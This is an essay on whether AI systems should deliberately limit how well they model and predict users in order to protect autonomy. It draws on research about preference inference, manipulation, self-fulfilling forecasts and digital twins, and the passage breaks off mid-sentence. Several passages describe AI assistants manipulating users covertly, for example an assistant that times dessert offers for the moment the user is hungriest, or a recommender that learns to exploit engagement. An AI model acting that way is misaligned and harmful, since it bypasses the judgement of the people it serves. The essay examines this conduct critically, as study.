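# Should AI systems limit how well they predict people, to protect autonomy?

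## What would it mean for an AI to limit its model of a person?

AI systems that serve people also predict them. A music service predicts which songs a listener will play to the end, and a chatbot predicts which answers a reader will accept. Each prediction depends on a model of the person, meaning whatever in the system lets it forecast what that person will do, think or feel. A good model improves the service but also makes the person easier to steer. To protect personal autonomy, designers could deliberately keep such models weak or restrict what systems do with them, though either choice has drawbacks.

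Suppose a woman has used an AI assistant to order her meals for a year. On most weekdays she asks for soup or a rice bowl. On Thursdays she works late, orders fried chicken and a dessert, and usually regrets the dessert by Friday morning. At 7:30 on a Thursday evening, the assistant can predict her whole order before she opens the app. It can prepare the cart for her to confirm with one tap. It can remind her of what she said on Sunday about eating less sugar. Or it can wait until 8:45, when she is hungriest, and send her a half-price offer on the large dessert. All three actions use the same forecast, and a more accurate forecast would improve the sales pitch as much as the help.

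Much of this assistant already exists. The News International's *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent* (2026) describes a service from the American delivery company DoorDash that lets customers text an agent a dish, a mood or a request for their regular order. The agent searches local restaurants and sends back a suggested cart. DoorDash's engineering blog describes using a language model, a system trained to predict text, to infer from a customer's restaurant history which groceries she might like. For the engineer who wrote the post, it suggested hot pot soup base, potstickers and burritos, all of which the engineer loves and often buys. Another DoorDash post describes producing personalised suggestions in batches, for millions of customers at a time, before they start looking.

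### Predicting, inferring and influencing

Predicting the user means forecasting what she will order. Inferring her preferences means using her orders, words and other behaviour to work out what she wants. Influencing her means changing what she believes, wants or does. People often fail to distinguish these when they say that a system "knows what you want", but a system can do well at one while failing at another.

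Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks to match. The owner cannot leave an open bag of Doritos alone, so he keeps a few small bags in the house and never a large one. The pantry detects only that the crisps disappear, so it replaces the small bags with large ones, then adds more large bags, and the owner eats far more of them than he wants to. The pantry forecast his eating correctly at every step. It was meant to learn his preferences, but it "merely learns what you will eat". Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The goal concerns a mental state, but the data record only behaviour. Inferring the mental state from the behaviour requires a theory of how one produces the other, and more data will improve the forecast without supplying that theory.

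Besides the hypothetical pantry, Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook's feed. The algorithm ranked Black friends' posts lower for White users in the United States and Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users in India, even after the auditors controlled for how much the content interested each user. When asked directly, the same users said they valued posts by friends from their own ethnic group and the other group about equally. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to fast, automatic clicking, which the algorithm treated as preference. A laboratory experiment supports this explanation, since time pressure increased the bias, but it used a simplified recommender rather than Facebook itself.

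A model with a better theory of how people choose can infer some of the preferences that their behaviour hides. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still get that person's values wrong. In one of their simulations, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the agent prefers donuts. Their own model allows for temptation, the extra pull of whatever is close at hand, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This narrowly reverses the standard model's conclusion, but three meals are little evidence under any theory. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes that personalised systems keep several explanations of the same behaviour open and revise them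 as evidence comes in. For example, a user who orders chicken on Thursdays may love it, or may order it only because nothing else nearby delivers after eight.

Influence does not require prediction, since a menu influences whoever reads it, even if nobody has predicted what that reader will do. A prediction lets a seller choose which offer to show a particular customer, and when.

### Models of one person and models of people

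An individual-level model predicts one person's behavior from data about that person, such as a year of their Thursday food orders. A population-level model predicts how people in general behave, for instance that customers order richer food late at night. The boundary between the two is not entirely firm, because a population-level model can make predictions about a specific person from very little information about them.

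Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, writes such a system as a function, $P_W : D_i \mapsto A_i$, where $W$ is a stock of data about many other people, $D_i$ is the little data the system has on person $i$, and $A_i$ is the unknown fact it returns about her. The function's actual output is a probability, such as the probability that she is pregnant. Mühlhoff calls the jump from that probability to treating her as pregnant the prediction gap. The example comes from American retailers, which could use loyalty-card and credit-card records to see which shoppers eventually bought baby products, find early signs in those shoppers' previous purchases, and look for the same signs in other customers in order to send them advertising. A new user of the meal assistant who has placed only two orders is in the same position as those other customers. Even if she refuses to share anything more, the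 system can still make predictions about her from those orders and $W$, which millions of other people have already supplied.

Models also differ in whether people can read them. *From Models to Agents* (Das, 2026), a talk on DoorDash's recommendations, presents a "consumer memory", an explicit profile kept in ordinary language. Engineers can open it, and the company could let the customer read it and delete a line. Such a profile gives what *Pixelated Person*, a chapter on algorithmic personalisation, calls "a picture of who someone is based on who they were".

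A language model can also draw conclusions about its user that nobody has written into a profile. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a "user model" as the inferences a language model makes about someone during their interaction. In the paper's test, a user mentions one fact, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model then has to fill in fields like gender and religion.

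Researchers disagree about how much such answers depend on an internal picture of the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from an open chatbot's internal activity. The probes scored between 0.91 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes using only short runs of words and letters in the users' messages, without a language model, and also scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The probes may therefore have picked up the wording of the synthetic conversations. The chatbot may still have a picture of its user, but these scores cannot establish that it does.

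Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, offer better evidence because they changed a model's internal state and measured the effect. They compressed a language model's internal state after a conversation into 128 numbers, chosen so that those numbers alone would reproduce the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Then they shifted the numbers and wrote them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this flipped 78 per cent of the answers about the user, against 13 per cent for a random change of the same size. In their example, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low moves the travel suggestions towards cheaper options. But the edits also flipped 37 per cent of answers about attributes the researchers had not targeted.

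Deleting the meal assistant's profile of its user doesn't necessarily delete its model of her. If she types "something cheap, the kids are starving", a language model can treat her as a parent on a budget without any stored history.

### Autonomy, persuasion and manipulation

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by choices and values that are one's own. Philosophers dispute what this demands, but the definition is close to the one in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021), which centres on self-rule and includes the ability to develop one's own sense of what matters. On this account, an autonomous person is free to depart from her past choices, so an assistant that holds its user to last year's orders can fail to respect her autonomy even if it sells her nothing. The paper also treats violations as a matter of degree. Having to stop at a red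 light hardly affects anyone's autonomy, while obstructing someone's religion does. Steering someone towards one unwanted dessert is a similarly minor violation to the red light, but using the same method to steer their borrowing or medical care is more serious.

Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish several ways autonomy can suffer. An assistant that refuses to order a user's dessert for her own good is paternalistic. If it lists the salad first, it nudges her. They allow this as long as the designer could openly declare the cue and the user would accept it. If she stops choosing and eats whatever the assistant sends, she has deferred to it, and her autonomy shrinks even though nobody has tricked her.

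Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, usually without that person noticing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion by awareness and assent. Someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The Sunday reminder is persuasion if the user asked for it. The offer at a quarter to nine looks like manipulation, because she doesn't know why it comes then. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses "persuasion" more widely, for any influence that appeals to a person's decision-making and that the person could in principle resist, including manipulation as the covert kind. A finding about "persuasive AI" in this wider sense may therefore concern either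 honest advocacy or manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition of manipulation. They characterise it through four notions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender built to maximise engagement may do best by drawing people into a long video series, because viewers who have already watched for hours tend to carry on whether or not they enjoy it. Nobody at the company has to plan this. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a system with too little data or training may never learn it.

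A system has intent, in this sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. This implies nothing about an inner life. If the meal assistant tries out message times at random, one message may catch the user at her weakest by accident. But if she then mutes evening notifications and the dessert offers start to arrive on her train home instead, accident becomes a poor explanation.

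Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. It does not require a lie. Carroll and colleagues note that someone trying to keep a person off a plane can talk about real recent crashes. The listener does not see why the subject came up.

Harm is the most contested of the four. When organ-donor forms register everyone who does not object, registrations rise steeply, because people tend to keep the default. Many would call that a good result, but one can still object that it bypassed people's deliberation. A common test for harm compares how a person fares with the system to how she would have fared without it, which requires specifying the alternative. For the meal assistant, that could be using a rival app or having no food at home.

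Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They reject the cautious proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation, because a good tutoring program is designed to influence its pupils through the order of its exercises and would be useless if it didn't. Incentives and covertness seem to be more practical targets than harm and intent, because a designer can change what a system is rewarded for, or tell users why they received a message, without first needing an agreed theory of harm or test for machine intent.

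### Four places for a limit

A limit on data restricts what the assistant collects. It might keep one month of orders instead of a year, or drop the time of day, which would make the Thursday pattern harder or impossible to detect. The user would have to repeat things she would rather say once, such as a nut allergy. As the pregnancy case shows, strangers' purchases can still reveal part of what she withholds.

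The assistant could instead keep every order but be limited in what it may infer from them. It could record that she has stopped ordering sushi and wine without drawing any conclusion about pregnancy, or record late dinners without labeling her as someone whose resolve fails at night. This limit is fairly easy to enforce with an explicit profile, which can be checked for forbidden inferences. It is much harder to enforce with a language model, because the conclusion may never appear as text, and the spillover that Holmov and colleagues measured suggests that removing one inference can disturb others.

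A limit on use lets the assistant keep its forecast but restricts what it may do with it. The assistant could still fill the cart on Thursday and give the reminder she asked for, but it could not time an offer for when she is hungry. She loses no convenience, but she has to trust the company, which still has everything it needs to break the rule and may have reasons to. The published description of the talk by Das lists gains in "relevance and conversion". Conversion is the share of visits that end in a purchase, so a dessert she regrets on Friday counts towards it as much as one she is glad she bought.

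Under a limit on pre-emption, the assistant may not act before the customer has chosen. It would not prepare a cart or send a suggestion until she mentioned dinner, and it might show her the whole menu before its own guess. The texting agent described in The News International already starts from the customer's message, while the batches of suggestions described on DoorDash's blog are ready before she arrives. With the limit, she would lose the one-tap order but have time to want something different this Thursday.

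Limits on data and inference weaken the model, which protects the user but also makes the assistant less useful to her. An assistant that cannot distinguish the orders she places when tired from those she has thought through cannot target her tiredness with an offer. But it also cannot recognize that a dessert she ordered while tired was a lapse, so it will assume she wants the dessert and suggest it again.

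## Does being predicted make a person less free?

Every limit on the meal assistant deprives its user of some benefit, so a designer needs a reason to impose one. One possible reason is that prediction itself makes the user less free. People who say this may be making any of four independent claims: that nobody chooses freely if someone already knows the choice, that a free person must be able to prove a forecast wrong, that forecasting people treats them as things, or that forecasts bring about what they predict.

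### Knowing in advance

Theologians worked on this problem long before engineers did. Suppose God knew yesterday that a woman would order fried chicken tonight. God cannot be mistaken, so she will order it. Nobody can change the past, including what God knew yesterday. It seems to follow that she cannot order anything else.

The argument seems convincing partly because of a logical error. Nobody can know something false, so it is necessarily true that if God knew she would order chicken, she orders chicken. It does not follow that once God knows, she has to order chicken. If she had been going to order soup, God would have known that instead. Augustine compared foreknowledge with memory, arguing that foreseeing an event need not force it to happen, just as remembering an event does not force it to have happened.

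The point about yesterday is harder to answer, because her choice tonight apparently cannot change what God already knew. But that argument requires a knower who cannot be wrong, and the assistant can be. Its forecast is a number on a server, perhaps 0.9 for chicken. She can order soup without changing the past, because the number would stay as it was and the forecast would have been a poor one.

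The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks a real prediction machine would still matter to freedom. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if physical laws fix everything they do. Aaronson distinguishes a strong form of this view, in which people would be free even if a machine could forecast all their choices, from a weak form, in which freedom is compatible with mechanical laws but not with such a machine. The distinction has some force, because the fact that a woman's brain obeys physics gives nobody power over her, but a machine that could scan her and print out her decisions for the next year would let someone else know what she will decide before she has thought about it.

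Aaronson's essay is about what he calls Knightian freedom, a physical unpredictability that goes beyond probability. A radioactive atom lacks it because physicists know the exact odds of decay, even though nobody can say when the atom will decay. Whether people have it depends on how the brain works. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so a brain scan might inevitably miss something that affects choice. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most decisions anyway. It adds that Aaronson admitted a person can be predictable and still be free.

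I would not stretch that case to cover the Thursday forecast, which rests on a habit that her colleagues may have noticed too.

### Proving the forecast wrong

A woman who hears that she is about to order chicken can order soup. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, built a proof on this everyday fact. It needs a person who wants to be unpredictable more than she wants any particular option. Let $\bar{u}_i$ be the value to her of option $i$ when someone has predicted it, and $u$ the extra value of doing something unpredicted. Scriven calls her contrapredictive if

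$$u > \max_i \bar{u}_i - \min_i \bar{u}_i .$$

Say a diner values chicken at 10, soup at 8 and a rice bowl at 7, and gets another 4 from surprising the assistant. That 4 is more than the difference between the dishes she likes most and least, so whatever the assistant predicts, she does better by ordering something else.

She could roll a die, and the assistant would then be right one time in three. Scriven's proof gives her a better method. Suppose she knows everything the assistant knows about her and can calculate whatever follows from it. If that information implies that she will order chicken, she can work this out and order soup instead. The prediction is then false, so the information contained a mistake. Accurate information therefore could not have implied any particular order. Keeping the forecast secret does not help, because she can work it out herself. Scriven concludes that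 such a prediction cannot be made, even in secret.

An assistant can't make its forecast accurate by reversing it to allow for a person's defiance, because she can work out the reversal too and defies whichever forecast comes last.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found that the proof tacitly assumes the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor must finish for its failure to mean anything, and the avoider must finish for the failure to happen. But each calculation has to take account of the other, so the amount of computing power one side needs depends on how much the other uses. Lewis and Richardson accept that a strong enough predictor could beat any given avoider, and vice versa, but it does not follow that both can finish against each other.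 Similarly, two children trying to name the bigger number can each top any number the other has named, but they cannot both win.

This reply does not cover the everyday case, in which someone announces the forecast and even a simple device can defy it. Dorst describes such a device in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. It turns on a green light when given the prediction "red" and a red light when given the prediction "green". No embedded predictor, meaning one inside the same universe whose forecast goes into the device, can get it right, though an observer outside that universe could forecast the device perfectly. Since the device can defy predictions without being free, the ability to defy them cannot be what makes people free.

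For someone ordering dinner, the useful part of this exchange is its account of who finishes calculating the prediction. The meal company has a year of her orders, the records of millions of other customers and far more computing power. She cannot reconstruct its forecast, so she can defy it only if the company tells her what it is, and to that extent the worry is about secrecy.

A prediction can also restrict a person when it isn't secret. Scriven imagines an insurance agent who looks at a man's driving record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The man sees that the agent expects another crash, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong, but he still has no insurance.

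### What people do when someone predicts them

Experiments suggest that learning of a prediction can change what people choose. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash* describes a study in which customers who believed that their past choices made their future ones predictable moved away from the option they liked best. They felt less threatened when the researchers called their choices "consistent" instead of "predictable". The researchers helped write the article, which gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The direction still matters, because a woman who orders soup only to defy a forecast gives up the dinner she wanted.

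Other people go along with a prediction they have not seen. Naito and Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always holds one dollar. Box B holds three dollars if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed. Whatever Box B holds, taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B.

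In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study of 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with the AI and about 15 per cent with a random process. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference. The AI did not actually predict anyone's choice; the researchers only said that it had. In a third study, which used stories about a job interview, a data coupon and freelance work, a human expert's prediction influenced people somewhat more than an AI's.

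Naito and Shirado argue that giving up the dollar can be rational for someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. This is doubtful for the average participant. If she thinks the AI is right with probability $p$, she expects $3p$ dollars from Box B alone and $1 + 3(1-p)$ from both boxes, so by this reasoning she should give up the dollar only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI reliably higher than those who took the dollar. Some participants may have been above the threshold, but others seem to have deferred to the prediction more than their own beliefs justified.

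In an older experiment, even more people took one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a 1992 study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 65 per cent of 40 participants did so. But it also gives reasons to doubt that they faced a genuine Newcomb problem, including that they had no good grounds for believing in the predictor. The payoffs also differed. With 20 points in the sure box and either 250 or nothing in the other, the same reasoning favours one box if the predictor is right more than 54 per cent of the time.

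Telling people about a forecast gives them the chance to defy it, but it can also influence what they do, and not always in the same direction.

### People as things

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to predicting people even when nobody is pressured. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), she compares AI forecasts with those of oracles and court astrologers. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, Véliz (2026) writes that forecasting people as one forecasts the weather treats them as "inert objects" rather than agents who can defy their odds. She had made a similar argument in a *Wired* essay, which Pennington (2022) quotes at length. On this view, respecting someone includes acknowledging that she can change herself and her circumstances. If others decide what her future will be and treat her accordingly, they deny her that chance.

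The philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes toward people in 1962, and the distinction helps explain the complaint. In the participant attitude, we deal with someone as a party to a relationship, so we can resent, thank or forgive her. In the objective attitude, we see her as something to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought the objective attitude was sometimes acceptable. A doctor may need it, and anyone may retreat into it when a relationship becomes a strain, but it becomes disturbing when it is the only attitude taken toward a person.

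Friends often predict each other, which counts against any claim that prediction itself belongs to the objective attitude. Someone who has eaten with a woman for years may know what she will order before she opens the menu, and she may be pleased by this. Her colleagues may be certain she would hand in a lost wallet. They can predict this because they know what she values, and it would be strange to say she would be freer if she sometimes kept it.

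Harry Frankfurt's account of ownership supports the same point, because ownership depends on whether a person endorses the desire she acts on. He describes two addicts who both take the drug, one who endorses the craving and one who wishes it away. An observer could predict them equally well. Similarly, the meal assistant can predict that the user will choose both the chicken and the dessert on Thursdays, but the user may endorse only her desire for the chicken.

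Véliz sometimes goes beyond her argument about respect. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* argues that when forecasts of people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what they do. Her extreme example is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict. Control makes people predictable, but so do habit, character and train timetables, so accuracy alone cannot show that anyone is in control. She also holds that there are no facts about the future. In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of her book in The Philosopher, Martin Cohen replies that some statements about tomorrow seem plainly true, such as that the sun will rise in the east. Her argument about respect does not need this stronger claim, because even a correct forecast can be a bad reason for refusing to hear someone out.

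The friend and the company differ mostly in what happens after the forecast. If the woman says she wants soup, her friend passes the menu and perhaps asks why. A rejected job applicant often has nobody to tell that the forecast was wrong. Véliz objects that people cannot contest such decisions, because they come from pattern-matching rather than stated criteria. The objection, then, is to letting a forecast replace the conversation, and it would also apply to a human manager who did the same.

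### Forecasts that make themselves true

A weather forecast does not affect the rain. A forecast about a person can affect what she does, because other people act on it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys it, and the model's expected error is

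$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one case, $Z$. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it has itself produced. Retraining it on those data would change nothing.

A made-up bank shows how this can go wrong. The bank forecasts that a share $p$ of some group of borrowers will default, and it charges them more interest the higher $p$ is. Higher payments cause more defaults. Suppose the true default rate is

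$$d(p) = 0.06 + 0.7p .$$

If the bank starts with a forecast of 10 per cent, 13 per cent of borrowers default. It retrains and forecasts 13 per cent, and then about 15 per cent default. The figures keep rising towards 20 per cent, where forecast and outcome agree. If the bank starts at 40 per cent, they fall towards 20 per cent instead. At 20 per cent the model is accurate, but the bank's own prices account for 14 of those 20 points, because only 6 per cent of these borrowers would have defaulted if it had treated them as safe.

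Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down like this when the data respond mildly enough to the model, which here means that the 0.7 must be below 1. They also distinguished a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest error once its own effects on the data are included. If the error for each borrower is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0, the stable forecast of 20 per cent has an average error of 0.16. A forecast of zero is too optimistic, but its average error is only 0.06 because nearly everyone then repays. Checking the stable model against its data would not reveal that another forecast has a lower error, because the stable model matches its data perfectly.

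In Naito and Shirado's final study, one group of participants played five rounds with an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. Fewer of them took only Box B as the rounds went on. Across this group and another whose AI always predicted one box, the predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although neither AI ever updated its predictions. The researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But predicting two boxes also kept Box B empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round. Participants may just have learned to take the dollar. Their belief in the AI's accuracy did not rise, which fits that explanation. The prediction came true at least partly because it changed what people earned, much as the bank's forecast changed what they owed.

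Refusals are harder to study because no one sees how the rejected person would have done. In *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, Véliz imagines an applicant whom an algorithm rates 75 per cent likely to be a bad employee. A company with safer candidates will not hire her. If the rating is right, 25 of every 100 such applicants would have done the job well, but the company rejects all 100 and never learns which 25. In the Oxford podcast *Prophecy*, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss what happens if most employers use similar systems. The applicant is rejected everywhere, and her unemployment looks like proof that the algorithm was right.

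Forecasts about people do not always come true in this way. Véliz gives the example of Muhammad Ali, who predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier in 1971. She says the prediction drove Frazier to fight harder and beat him. Frazier could respond because he heard the prediction and had the means to prove it wrong, while a job applicant usually doesn't hear the prediction and has no means to disprove it.

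In *The Prediction Society* (2025), the legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue that predictions differ from other personal data in several ways. The first is what they call the unfalsifiability problem. A borrower can show that a bank has her address wrong, but not that its forecast of her default is wrong, because the repayment date hasn't arrived, and if the bank refuses the loan it never will. They add that predictions built on past data tend to hold people to their pasts, that institutions intervene before anyone has done anything, and that forecasts can fulfil themselves. Better accuracy would not remove all of these problems. An extract on TeachPrivacy, Solove's website, uses the example of the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The arrests are unfair even if the predictions are more reliable than a trial.

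### Acting before the choice

An assistant can also preempt a person's choice without refusing her anything. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) call it "interception" when a system anticipates what a person would have started doing and does it first. They look for it in what people make, the situations they act in, and how they relate to their own desires. An assistant that drafts an email takes over some of the small choices that would have made the email the sender's own. An assistant that reads someone's calendar, messages and location can tell her when to leave for a meeting before she has thought about it. A companion chatbot built to hold a user's attention may give her desires she would not otherwise have formed.

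Schiller and colleagues start from the view that people keep forming their selves through their dealings with others. Preferences both shape this process and result from it, so what people do can affect what they later want. That makes the timing of help important. On a Thursday evening, the meal assistant's user may not yet want anything in particular. If a full cart is waiting, she may accept it without asking herself what she would like. The company then records the chicken as her choice and makes its next forecast with more confidence.

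They see two ways this could develop. An assistant that scores well by predicting its user might hold her to her existing preferences, making it harder for her to notice that she wants something else. Or it might learn to exploit how changeable she is, trying one thing after another to keep her engaged. They think commercial systems may do both. They also worry about ownership. If the assistant planned the week and it went badly, she may blame the assistant, with some reason.

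This argument is philosophical rather than empirical. Human secretaries have long anticipated what their employers want, and Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of a king who feared that writing would ruin memory. They reply that a secretary has her own point of view, while an AI assistant works from inside the user's. That difference seems less important than how much the assistant does and how habitually the user relies on it. A secretary who books a table once leaves her employer plenty of other decisions, but an assistant that fills every shopping cart may leave its user few occasions to want something new. Handing over a chore can also free attention for choices a person cares about more, so the loss depends on which choices the assistant takes over.

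According to research reported in INSEAD Knowledge, companies seem to threaten people's sense of autonomy less when they track settled preferences than when they track preferences that are still forming. The researchers suggest that companies might use purchase histories but not searches or price comparisons. A system that tracks someone comparing menus can try to influence her before she decides.

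### Which limits the arguments support

Foreknowledge gives little reason to weaken the meal assistant's model. It might justify a limit on data if a machine could copy someone closely enough to forecast her whole life, because rules about later use would not undo the copy. The defiance argument supports a limit on use, which is that a company should not act on a forecast about someone while hiding it from her. Because announcing a forecast can sway her, the assistant could let her look up its forecasts instead of announcing one before each dinner.

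Véliz's objection is a reason to limit how systems use what they learn about people, especially when a forecast settles a question that the person could have answered herself. It doesn't rule out knowing people well. Employers and lenders would need to let applicants contest decisions, and would sometimes need to ignore predictions that are probably right. Limiting what systems may infer would be a blunter remedy, but it may be the only workable one for conclusions that nobody can be trusted to ignore.

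The case that prediction threatens autonomy is strongest when a forecast changes the outcome or arrives before the person has chosen. A bank can test whether its forecasts change outcomes by lending to some people its model would reject, though some of those loans will go bad. When a forecast arrives before the choice, there should be a limit on how far a system can act on it, at least while the person's preference is still forming. For the woman ordering dinner, that limit could be as small as leaving her cart empty on Thursday evening until she presses a button to fill it.

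## How well can AI predict people, and does that let it steer them?

Making the meal assistant worse at predicting its user would protect her from being steered only if it can predict her well now and those predictions help the company influence her. Researchers have mostly tested prediction and persuasion in separate experiments. Language models are now fairly good at predicting how people in general behave, but much worse at predicting how one person will differ from the rest. They can also shift people's political opinions in a few minutes of conversation, though in the largest set of experiments so far, giving them personal data about the listener did little to make them more persuasive.

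### One model for 160 experiments

Centaur is one of the broadest attempts to predict human behaviour with a single model. Binz and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. It covers more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. In one experiment, people decide whether to plant trees in a north or a south garden, and learn from the points they earn which kind grows best where. The text describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed. Centaur predicts each key press from the text before it.

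Researchers score such a model by the probability $p$ it gave to the choice the person made, usually as $-\ln p$, where lower is better. If Centaur gave that choice an 80 per cent chance, it would score 0.22, compared with 0.69 for treating the choice as a coin toss. Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed the cover story, altered the structure of a task or moved to a new domain.

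Centaur is closer to a model of a population than to a model of an individual. It can use what a participant did earlier in the same experiment, but Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 neglects individual differences. They hope to add information such as age, personality and socioeconomic status.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical quirks in the data. They tested this by changing its input in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Another removed everything except the keys participants had pressed. The third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. If Centaur had followed that order, it would have predicted the participants badly.

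Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding deleted or replaced the instructions. It beat them on two when given only a string of key presses. It did best with the original text, so the rest of the text made some difference. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, which could include people's tendency to repeat a key or to alternate. They add that their results do not invalidate the general approach.

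This is a serious criticism for a psychologist who wants a theory of the mind, but it shouldn't reassure someone who worries about being predicted. A company can forecast from a customer's rice bowl yesterday that she will have soup tonight, without knowing why she alternates. The criticism matters more for steering, because the company then needs to know how she would respond to an offer she has never seen, and it can't get that from a model that has only learned the pattern of her past choices.

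Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a rule that predicts people's choices. In one task, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple written rule missed, then revised the rule to weigh the number of good ratings against the reliability of the experts who gave them. The new rule fitted the data about as well as Centaur, and a seller could use it to predict how customers would react to ratings they had not yet seen.

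### Comparing a forecast with the person herself

People do not always answer a question the same way twice, so a model should not be expected to match every answer. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy with test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again later.

Toubia and colleagues put more than 500 questions to 2,058 people in the United States. They gave a language model a written profile of each person, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person. Such a model is called a digital twin. According to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, the twins had an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, which was about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark. If $c$ is people's consistency with themselves, then

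$$\frac{0.717}{c} \approx 0.877, \qquad c \approx 0.82 .$$

People matched their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches are probably due to carelessness, but some may be due to people changing their minds.

Park and colleagues built their agents mainly from interviews. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and each person's transcript, about 6,500 words long, went into the model's prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched people's answers 83 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The score was 86 per cent when the agents also had survey answers, and 74 per cent for agents that had only demographic facts. It was 80 per cent on a personality test but only 66 per cent on economic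 games, in which people make decisions about money.

These percentages can overstate how accurately a twin predicts a person. Twin studies often give partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833, because it missed by one step out of a possible six. A twin can therefore score well by predicting a typical answer for everyone.

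Peng and colleagues took digital twins built from the Toubia data and tested how well they predicted 164 outcomes in new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that twins with a full profile had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. The hundreds of answers in a full profile therefore improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over no information. Random answers scored 0.629, which would be 77 per cent of the human benchmark if people's consistency on these questions was also about 82 per cent.

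### Right on average, wrong about the person

A model can predict a group well without being able to predict its individual members. Suppose a hundred customers say how likely they are to order dessert tonight, and a model answers the same question as a digital twin of each customer. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the customers would leave the average and the spread unchanged, but a twin's answer would no longer help predict its own customer's answer.

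Wang and colleagues checked for this problem by reconstructing 12 behavioural experiments from the Toubia data. One was on framing, in which people see one of two descriptions of the same choice. The description shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. To see whether they also knew who would answer higher or lower than others who had read the same description, the researchers calculated

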